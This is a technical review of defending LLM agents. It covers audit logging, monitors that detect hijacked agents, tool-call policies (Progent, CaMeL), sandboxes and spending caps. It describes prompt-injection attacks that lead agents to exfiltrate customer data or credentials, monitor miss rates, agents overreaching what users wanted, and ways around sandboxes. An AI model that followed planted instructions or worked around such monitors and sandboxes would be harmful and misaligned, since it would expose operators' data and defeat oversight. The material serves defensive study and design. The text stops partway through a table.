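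Abuse can also go unnoticed when an agent gives correct answers while running up a large bill. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes LeechHijack, an attack that makes an agent do computing work for the attacker while its output still looks normal.

### A useful record of one tool call

A basic log might list only the time, the tool and whether the call succeeded. Suppose a customer asks where order 4417 is, and the agent ends up sending an email to a stranger. A fuller record of that email might look like this:

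| Field | Example entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer 20815 | Whose rights should have applied |
| Agent | Support agent, version 12 | Which settings and credentials were in use |
| Task | Find order 4417 | Whether the call served the request |
| Source of the instruction | Customer's message and an attached file | Where planted text may have come from |
| Arguments | Send the file "accounts" to the contact "Partner" | What the model requested |
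| Resolved target | An address outside the company | Where the data went |
| Child processes | A program that converted the file to PDF | What else ran because of the call |
| Network connections | Company mail server | Whether data also left by another route |
| Tokens and cost | 22,000 tokens, $0.08 | Whether the cost was normal for this task |

The log should have a separate field for the resolved target, because arguments often contain names that other software translates. For example, "Partner" looks harmless if the log doesn't show the address it refers to.

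The source of the instruction is the hardest log field to fill in. The runtime can record which material was in the context, but it can't determine which passage led the model to make the call, so the log can only list candidates.

Surapani and colleagues also propose recording the permissions in force at the time, the result of each policy check, and any agents that passed the task along. They recommend removing sensitive values from the recorded arguments, since attackers may try to steal a log full of customer data.

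The runtime alone can't complete the rows on child processes and network connections, because a program started through the shell doesn't report back to it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects this information with small monitoring programs inside Linux. It reads the agent's messages to the model just before they are encrypted and gives each new prompt a label. The label passes to any process the agent starts or file it writes, and to any process that later opens that file.

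In one test, an agent created an hourly job that connected to an attacker's machine. The system's scheduler started the job, so the connection didn't come from any of the agent's own processes. AgentLoupe still traced it to the conversation in which the agent created the job. Bao and colleagues argue that an earlier tool, AgentSight, would fail to do this because it follows only the agent's own processes and matches events that happen close together.

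Monitoring made three coding tasks take between 4.5% and 8% longer. The evidence of its accuracy is limited to two case studies, and the researchers haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

### What a sequence reveals

Even complete records can look harmless one at a time. Here are the agent's four calls for the customer with the missing order:

| Call | Viewed separately | Viewed in sequence |
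|---|---|---|
| 1. Read order 4417 | Routine lookup | Answers the customer's question |
| 2. Open the file attached to the message | Routine | Last thing the agent read before it left the task |
| 3. List the 40 customers who spend the most | Permitted search | Has nothing to do with order 4417 |
| 4. Email a file to an outside address | Permitted email | Contains the list from call 3 and goes to none of those customers |

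To produce the last column, the monitoring software has to trace the emailed file back to call 3. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls when text from the first one's result reappears in the second one's arguments. This method misses data that the agent has reworded. A more cautious monitor could treat every email as possibly containing anything the agent has read during the session, but it would flag many ordinary replies.

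### Rules, normal behaviour and a second model

An operator can search these records with fixed rules. A rule for the customer service agent might raise an alarm whenever an email contains data about someone other than its recipient. OWASP suggests more general rules, such as flagging an agent that calls the same tool repeatedly within an unusually short time, but gives no detection rates for them. Rules are fast, and an analyst can see why an alarm went off, but they catch only the kinds of abuse that someone anticipated.

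Another approach is to compare each run with the agent's normal behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual order of tool calls and how their contents relate to one another, then flags sequences that break either pattern. Such a system could flag an agent that lists customers by spending for the first time, even if nobody had written a rule about it. But it might also flag the first request for that list when an employee has a good reason to make it. Zavrak cites an earlier detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

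Zavrak's own classifiers learned from both normal and attacked sessions. He measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.64 with only tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments, while the best classifier reached 0.975 with the text of the arguments and results. An operator who keeps that text out of the log to protect privacy therefore loses most of the information useful for detection.

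The high score is less impressive for two reasons. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks in the main dataset targeted one, so the classifier may have partly recognised that model's writing style. Also, a weaker classifier caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that altered arguments alone, like the booking for 500 seats.

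A second model can also review the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that checks risky calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps most text planted by attackers away from the reviewer and prevents the agent's explanations from influencing its decision. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged.

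The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

| Detector | Test material | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's best classifier, first dataset | Benchmark sessions with altered arguments or results | 93% | 7% of normal sessions |
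| Zavrak's best classifier, second dataset | Shorter benchmark sessions with subtler attacks | 61% | 21% of normal sessions |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach; 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff | 83% | 0.4% of calls |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94% | Not measured on this set |

Only auto mode's false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary work, and that work was done by Anthropic's employees, so it may differ from work at other companies. The 52 cases were also real, but they involved an overeager agent instead of an attacker.

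Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from three newer tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a controlled study. On synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so this test is little evidence of how much the reviewer adds. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and has an interest in the outcome of all three tests.

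The methods also differ in speed. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small model that checks sequences of actions, takes 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for the language-model judges it cites. Its accuracy figures come from synthetic benchmarks. The reviewer in *Shall We Approve?*, which also examines the effects of a command, takes a median of 3.2 seconds, and one review in 20 takes longer than 6.4 seconds. A person would wait nearly three minutes for 50 such reviews, but the delay would hardly affect an overnight job. Zavrak's classifiers need the whole session, so they can't stop abuse in progress.

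### Twenty malicious calls in a million

Suppose a company's agents make one million calls a day, of which 20 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of malicious calls and flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so only about 1.8% of its alarms would be correct.

Overlooking this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, takes into account when scoring them. If π is the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

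Share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

When attacks are this rare, f matters far more than d. A detector that caught all 20 malicious calls but kept the same false-alarm rate would raise the share only to 2.0%. Reducing false alarms does much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.8% |
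| 0.01% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 64% |

At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the 1,018 alarms would take about 85 hours of work a day. Analysts who find nothing in 98% of cases may also start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

Published tests often understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were attacks, the detector would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, only one alarm in 250 would be real. With a better detector, which had an AUROC of 0.936, about 24% of alarms were real at the 2% rate, but a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks caught 68%.

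These detectors also flagged harmless runs more often when the runs resembled attacks, so a company whose agents regularly email reports to outside partners would get more false alarms than one whose agents only answer questions.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on a set in which 87% of runs had failed, and nearly every alarm was correct. If only 1% of runs failed, 6% of alarms would be correct. The paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alarms a team can handle. A team with time for 50 a day would examine the 50 most suspicious calls and accept missing some attacks ranked lower.

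A second check can remove many false alarms, but it can also discard correct ones. In auto mode, the longer review discarded about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct ones. This cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

### What an alarm should trigger

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how much work each one creates. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, a million harmless calls would produce 4,000 false alarms, too many for most teams to investigate. Auto mode blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent instead of sending each alarm to an analyst. The agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry.

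Ending the whole run at the first alarm would be much more disruptive. If false alarms were independent, 55% of harmless 200-call sessions would end early. Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Stopping a run early helps only if the alarm comes before the damage. *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step and can halt the agent before the next one, but in its experiments general-purpose models were poor at recognising abnormal runs. In the customer-record example, an alarm at call 3 would prevent the theft. After call 4 the data could not be recovered, though the company could still warn the 40 customers and block the attacker's address.

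Logs remain useful even when no detector raises an alarm. After investigators confirm one attack, they can search old logs for every session that opened the same file or sent data to the same address. A search this specific produces few false matches, even among millions of calls, but it works only if the company has kept each call's resolved target and the source of the instructions behind it.

### Protecting the log from the agent

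Many agents have a shell and permission to change files. If the log is an ordinary file on the same machine, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to delete the evidence. Surapani and colleagues report that a cybersecurity centre at NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents. OWASP recommends signed logs that nobody can alter.

The simplest protection is to send each log entry to a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but can't change or remove them. Operators can also include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the operator also has to regularly store the latest one somewhere the agent can't reach.

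A fingerprint can reveal that someone changed a log entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written. The runtime and the operating system should therefore write the log from what they observe. An agent's summary of its work is weak evidence, because the text that misled the agent may also have shaped the summary.

Attackers can influence the log's contents even if they can't edit it, since the arguments and results may contain text they wrote. An agent that investigates alarms should therefore have read-only access to the log and no way to send email or run commands.

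## Containing code execution with permissions, approval and sandboxes

An alarm may come too late, so an operator also needs barriers that limit what a command can do even when no detector recognises it as malicious.

### Five barriers between a command and the damage

Suppose a coding agent is working on a stranger's repository, and planted text leads it to request a shell command that runs the project's setup script. The script looks for access keys on the machine and sends them to the attacker. The table assumes the worst case, in which the model does whatever the attacker wants.

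| Barrier | What it still stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool available? | Every shell command, if the agent has no shell | Harm through the agent's other tools |
| Do the arguments satisfy policy? | Programs and values the operator hasn't allowed | An allowed program that does something unexpected |
| Must a person approve? | Actions the person recognises as wrong | Actions that look like ordinary setup |
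| What can the process reach? | Access to keys and files outside the project | Damage to the files it may change |
| Can data leave? | Connections to the attacker's server | Data sent through a permitted site |

The runtime checks the tool, the arguments and the approval before the command starts, so it has to evaluate the command by its text. Anthropic notes in its Claude Code documentation that the operating system enforces file and network limits on the running process, whatever the command's name suggests. This difference matters for a setup script, whose name reveals little about what it will do.

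Removing the shell is the simplest of these measures, but an agent that has to run tests needs one. Other tools can also do harm. In the AgentWorm experiment, agents without a shell kept spreading the worm's text.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software applies the rules, so planted text can't override them.

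Nobody could write separate rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy needs approval if it allows any call that the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can be met, compares the two policies. So an attacker who fools the model that drafts the rules still can't add a permission unnoticed.

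In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs approval to read email and post messages. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, Progent automatically restricts its messages to that account. The agent then reads an email with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

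Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

These results come from a setting that simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The solver's check blocked nothing, so the low rates mainly reflect how well the model drafted the rules. The initial rules alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so this review would take much less effort than checking every call.

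Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions a task needs. If the user asks for a working installation and a rule allows the setup script, the script will run. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted data

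CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values for the plan to use. Text planted in an email can't add a tool call, because the privileged model never reads the email.

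Planted text can still change a value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent with access to the user's private notes that drafts a reply to an email. The planted text makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its draft, and the agent then sends the draft as planned.

CaMeL therefore also labels data by where it came from and who may receive it. The labels stay with anything derived from the data, so a reply that quotes private notes is private too. Before each tool call, a policy compares the labels with the recipient. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes protecting the sequence of actions as separate from protecting the data those actions use.

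Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without data policies. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which tracks data similarly. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, so the number of attacks varies.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
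| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Separating the two models was enough to stop nearly every attack. Turning on the data policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. On these figures, the policies hardly seem worthwhile.

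But the benchmark contains many attacks that the separation stops easily. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never include. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested planted data that misleads an agent without adding a task. It found that 25.0% of attacks got past CaMeL without policies and 23.1% got past it with its normal policies. Only strict mode, which also tracks cases where untrusted data affects which branch of the plan runs, stopped them all.

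Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori allows a plan to specify in advance which outside data it will trust. This task requires the plan to trust the file, and no label can show whether the bill is genuine.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For instance, CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it, but not when the condition causes the program to leave it unchanged. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret. Their own system has machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of flaw, provided developers label data sources correctly.

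### How much security costs in completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) compared its own system with Progent and CaMeL, using GPT-4o mini on 629 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. Ma and Schmid had to adapt the released versions of Progent and CaMeL to the test.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
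| None | 31.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

CaMeL's task success is close to the 37.5% that Garby and colleagues measured with newer models. They also cite a comparison in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks. CaMeL completed roughly a third of tasks in all three tests, so a better model alone probably won't eliminate the loss in task success. Progent let more attacks through in this test than in its developers' own, but the developers used the larger GPT-4o.

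SecureClaw keeps sensitive data out of the agent's context and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary instead. To send an invoice, the agent proposes a message containing the reference. A policy program approves that exact request, and a separate program checks that nothing has changed before it inserts the invoice and sends the message. If an attacker changes the recipient after approval, the request fails.

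The summaries can still reveal secrets. Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive detail, and the summaries differed in 35 of them. The first 512 characters of a text field can pass through, which may be enough for a password.

Other researchers have adapted CaMeL to new settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a graphical interface. The privileged model writes a complete plan, including alternatives for different situations, before any model reads the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents.

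*CapLite* (2026) is meant for small models, which may not be able to write reliable programs or policies. It fixes the plan first, then checks where the values in each tool call came from. Without this check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks. The complete system finished only 25.6% of those tasks, so it is far from practical for general use.

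Attackers may find ways around these defences that fixed benchmarks miss. *CapLite* cites researchers who argue that defences outside the model have not been tested against attackers who adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) addresses part of this gap by generating attacks automatically, and even these had low success rates against CaMeL.

### When to ask a person

A person may know something that the rules don't cover, for example that a database marked "old" is still in use. Approval is most valuable before an irreversible action, such as a payment, a deletion or a public post. Asking takes a few seconds, a small delay compared with the possible loss.

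But a developer who has to approve every command will soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives this as a reason to set boundaries in advance instead of asking about each shell command. OpenAI faced the same problem when it built a sandbox for Codex on Windows, because tight limits on file changes would have caused constant approval requests.

The software vendor TrueFoundry cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal tests. A developer who used to get 100 prompts a day would get 16. It is more realistic to read 16 prompts carefully, but the 84% figure doesn't measure whether people make better decisions about them.

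Approval prompts and sandboxes are separate controls that users can easily confuse. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex's sandbox determines what a command can technically do, while its approval policy determines when Codex must ask. Under one policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Users can also switch off the prompts and keep the sandbox, while the "full access" setting removes both.

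Even an attentive user can judge only what the approval prompt displays. In 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that several popular coding tools showed prompts that misdescribed the action. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the problem critical or high in severity and fixed it. Anthropic argued that this was not a vulnerability in Claude Code, because the user had chosen to trust the folder and approved the change. It still added a warning, and versions from 2.1.173 handle the case differently. ITPro mentions no fix for Windsurf and reports no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

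Anthropic is right that the user gave consent, but consent to a misleading description provides little protection. A prompt should show the actual file, recipient or program the action will affect, and the runtime should do nothing until the user answers. If the user approves, the runtime should carry out exactly what the prompt showed, much as SecureClaw does with approved requests.

### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

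If the setup script passes the rules and the user approves it, what it can reach depends largely on how much its environment shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines.

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | Kernel, installed programs and whatever files the rules permit | Kernel and any folders the operator connects | Physical hardware and any folders the operator connects |
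| Overhead | Usually lowest: restricts an ordinary process | Usually low: needs its own set of files | Usually highest: runs a second operating system with its own memory |
| Consequence of a flaw | A faulty rule can expose the user's files, and a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine | A kernel flaw or careless configuration can expose the host | A flaw in the guest's kernel exposes only that virtual machine, but a hypervisor flaw can expose the host |

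A virtual machine is the strongest of the three against a hostile program, because the program would normally have to get through the hypervisor as well. But this advantage disappears if the operator shares the user's home folder with the virtual machine. A container can offer just as little protection if it has access to the service that manages containers on the host, because that service can start new containers with full access to the host.

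OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent-generated code on isolated computers such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who mustn't share data. The cloud version of Codex runs in OpenAI-managed containers and can download required packages during a setup phase before the agent starts. A malicious package could run while the network is still available, so valuable credentials shouldn't be accessible during setup.

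Operators also have to check which parts of an agent the sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not the agent's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points). The sandbox is off by default and doesn't work directly on Windows. To cover everything, Anthropic advises running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox software.

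Some settings can also let a command run outside the sandbox. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves the retry, so the user may see no prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Strict settings prevent both the retry outside the sandbox and this default.

A program may also harm the host without breaking out of its sandbox. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that software outside some agents' sandboxes trusted the agents' output, which undid the sandboxes' protection. Operators should therefore treat files from a sandbox as untrusted, even after the sandboxed program has stopped.

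### Files, network access and credentials

A file restriction has to cover both reading and writing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read almost every file on the computer, including those with saved credentials. The setup script could therefore read an access key it couldn't change. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to block those files themselves.

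Some files inside the project need protection too. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the files that hold the agent's settings, skills and hooks, because a command could otherwise add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. Codex offers a read-only profile, which lets the agent inspect a project without changing anything.

A network allowlist names the sites a program may contact. In Claude Code, the list starts empty, and sandboxed commands can connect only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Codex blocks network access by default. OpenAI's staff use Codex with a list of expected destinations, and it needs approval to contact an unfamiliar one.

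These limits would probably have stopped the 0DIN attack, in which a setup script fetched its malicious command through a DNS lookup. A command in Claude Code's sandbox can't reach the network directly, so the lookup should fail. But the agent might then ask to run the script outside the sandbox, and a user who wanted the project to work might agree.

An allowlist doesn't stop data from leaving through a permitted site, as the attacks through Hugging Face and GitHub comments showed. Anthropic's proxy normally checks the name of the requested site without inspecting the encrypted contents, so a program may be able to disguise where it is connecting. An operator who needs more certainty can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy then has access to everything the programs send, including passwords.

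Tool policies can help where network rules are too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email can't prevent data theft by email, whereas a tool policy can take account of where the data came from.

Credentials are safest outside the sandbox. The operator should remove any key that a command doesn't need. If a command does need a key, Claude Code can give the command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key when it sends a request to an approved site. The proxy must decrypt traffic to do this, an option Anthropic calls experimental.

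A placeholder prevents a malicious program from stealing the key and using it elsewhere later, but the program can still misuse the key while it runs. If the key lets the agent delete GitHub repositories, the program can delete them without learning the key. Limiting credentials to the task reduces this risk.

### A configuration for reviewing an unfamiliar repository

Suppose a company wants an agent to check a stranger's repository for security problems and write a report. The agent may run the project's tests, but it doesn't need to publish anything or change the code. One suitable setup is a disposable virtual machine with a sandbox inside it for shell commands.

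| Barrier | Setting | Effect if the model follows the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | File reading, file search and a shell; no web access, email, MCP servers or plugins | The agent can't post messages or load more components |
| Arguments | File tools accept only the repository and one output folder | The agent can't open the runtime's credentials |
| Approval | The runtime refuses every request to leave the sandbox | The agent can't persuade a tired user to make an exception |
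| Files | The repository is read-only, and shell commands can write only to the output folder | A script can't alter the code under review or the agent's settings |
| Network | Shell commands have no access; the virtual machine can contact only the model's provider | A script can't fetch a payload or send files to the attacker |
| Credentials | One short-lived key for the model's provider, hidden from shell commands | A script finds no keys for GitHub or the company's cloud services |
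| Machine | No shared folders, fixed processor, memory and disk limits, and deletion afterwards | Damage stays in the virtual machine unless the hypervisor has a flaw |

If the tests need other software packages, someone should download them beforehand on another disposable machine, because installation scripts can also be malicious. If the company later permits plugins, it should install only verified versions.

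The operator also has to make sure the repository can't change these settings. Claude Code normally accepts some sandbox settings from a project's files, including a list of commands to run outside the sandbox. From version 2.1.285, it ignores project settings that loosen the sandbox if the operator forbids unsandboxed retries, either when starting the agent or through the company's central settings. Forbidding them in a user's personal settings doesn't have this effect. The operator should also set Claude Code to stop if the sandbox can't start.

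If the model now follows planted instructions and runs the setup script, the script finds no company credentials and can't contact the attacker. It can still waste the machine's computing power, fill its disk up to the limit and delete the agent's draft report. The company loses some time and whatever it has paid the model's provider.

The most serious remaining risk is that the model wrongly reports malicious code as safe. Planted text may mislead it, and tests may appear to confirm its conclusion because a script like 0DIN's never receives its harmful command without network access. A person should therefore still check any code that downloads and runs other material before the company uses the project.

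The report could also pass the attack on, for example by recommending that the reader install a certain package. The company should open the report as plain text and not give it to another agent with wider permissions. The repository's contents still go to the model's provider, which matters if the repository is confidential.

An attacker who exploits an unknown flaw in the inner sandbox might also reach the provider's key and use the one permitted connection. They could then copy the repository and spend money until the key expires or reaches its limit. To reach anything else the company owns, they would also need a flaw in the hypervisor, unless someone had left a connection to the host.

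## Capping what an agent can spend

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but the agent that started the program can still keep making paid model calls. To limit the bill, an operator has to cap the cost of the whole task and enforce the cap with ordinary software.

### Sixty-three cases of overspending

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents running up unexpected costs, all through ordinary faults rather than attacks. The cases come from public GitHub reports about 21 software projects, filed between 2023 and April 2026. One user reported losing about $2,150, and another spent $235 on Claude Code in four days.

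Khan also kept 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature, and sorted all 110 by cause.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These counts are rough because two people who independently sorted the reports agreed only moderately on the causes. The catalogue shows that overspending recurs in software from many developers, but not how common it is, since Khan selected projects partly because their users had reported it.

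Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give a second-hand account of a much larger loss. Two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no budget or stopping condition.

Khan proposes setting aside the cost of each model call before making it. He compared this system with five existing setups on a task that kept retrying, with a spending cap of two US cents. All five exceeded the cap in each of 30 runs, while his system never did. The runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests.

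Three of the five setups limited the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost when some steps are far more expensive than others. The other two tracked spending, but added up the cost after each call, when the owner already had to pay for it. In another test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times a cap of about half a cent.

### Reserving the maximum cost before each request

The runtime can work out the most a request could use before sending it, because it has the complete input and sets a limit on the output:

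Maximum use = input tokens + output limit

If this is more than the remaining budget, the runtime refuses the request. Otherwise it reserves the full amount, sends the request, charges what the model actually used and returns the rest to the budget.

Suppose a task has 30,000 tokens left, and the agent tries to send 25,000 input tokens with an output limit of 8,000. The request could use 33,000 tokens, so the runtime refuses it, even though the answer might have used only 1,000.

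With an output limit of 4,000, the runtime would reserve 29,000 tokens and send the request. If the answer took 1,000 tokens, the runtime would deduct 26,000 and release the other 3,000, leaving 4,000 in the budget. The agent couldn't then make another call with the same context, so the runtime should tell it before this call that this is its last chance to answer.

A budget in money works the same way, with the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price per token. It should also include any tool fees.

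This check is needed even if the model is told to stay within a budget. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded a tight token limit set in their instructions. Planted text could also lead the model to ignore the limit, but it can't change how the runtime calculates what the agent has spent.

The method depends on a good estimate of the maximum cost. Khan's default estimator used the length of the text and reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Unused reservations don't necessarily cost the owner money, but they can block useful work near the cap. In a trial with a five-cent cap, his system refused 18 of 40 tasks, although it had spent only about four cents. Counting tokens with the provider's software made the reservations almost exact but added roughly one to two seconds per request.

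Providers of some reasoning models also charge for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. Khan puts the hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output, so the operator needs the provider's separate limit on reasoning too.

The final charge depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. In a simulation where the provider reported only half the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. Regularly comparing the runtime's records with the provider's bill would reveal such errors, though only after some overspending.

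### One budget for retries, sub-agents and recovery

A limit on each agent doesn't cap a task if agents can start more agents. If each may spend $1, the 85 agents in the earlier example of repeated delegation could spend $85. Ye and Tan therefore require the budgets that an agent gives its sub-agents to fit within its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ≤ R

R is the first agent's budget, and R₁ to Rₙ are the sub-agents' budgets. The first agent must also deduct whatever it gives the sub-agents from its own budget. If it has $10 and gives $3 to each of two sub-agents, it has $4 left.

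Sub-agents can share one budget instead, but they can exceed it if they all check it before any of them records its usage. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, and each needed 23 units for a call. In all 30 runs, all three checked the budget before any usage was recorded, so they all made their calls and used 69 units in total. Khan fixed this by adding a lock, which let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve its share.

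Programmers can forget to add a lock, so Khan also built a budget type in the programming language Rust. If a programmer copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a sub-agent, the program won't compile. This protection matters mainly when several agents work at once. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter enforced the cap just as well.

Dividing the budget in advance avoids the timing problem but can leave money unused. In Khan's test, each sub-agent had to reserve 31 units before its call. Splitting 60 units equally among three sub-agents gave each 20, so none could start. The shared budget with a lock had enough for one.

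Lost replies can also cause agents to exceed their budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which agents A and B share a budget of two payments, one each. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the system records the payment as failed and returns A's share to the budget. B spends that share on another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the two agents have made three payments.

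A payment may have gone through even if the system receives no reply. Zhu and Wang therefore either keep the money reserved until the system has proof that the payment succeeded or failed, or permanently write it off. This keeps spending within the cap, but a lost reply may make money that the task needs unavailable. They tested the method with simulated crashes on two processes and don't claim to have evaluated it in production.

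Recovery from failures must count toward the same spending limit. If restarting a failed task gave it a fresh budget, an attacker could keep the agent spending by making the task fail repeatedly.

### Limits on size, time, calls and parallel work

A token budget doesn't cover everything a task can use. An agent may use few tokens while waiting for a tool that never responds, or while calling a search service that charges for each query. *Bounded Autonomy*, a defence designed for these attacks, therefore combines its token budget with several other limits.

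| What the runtime limits | Setting in the experiments | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per task | 100 | Long loops of small requests |
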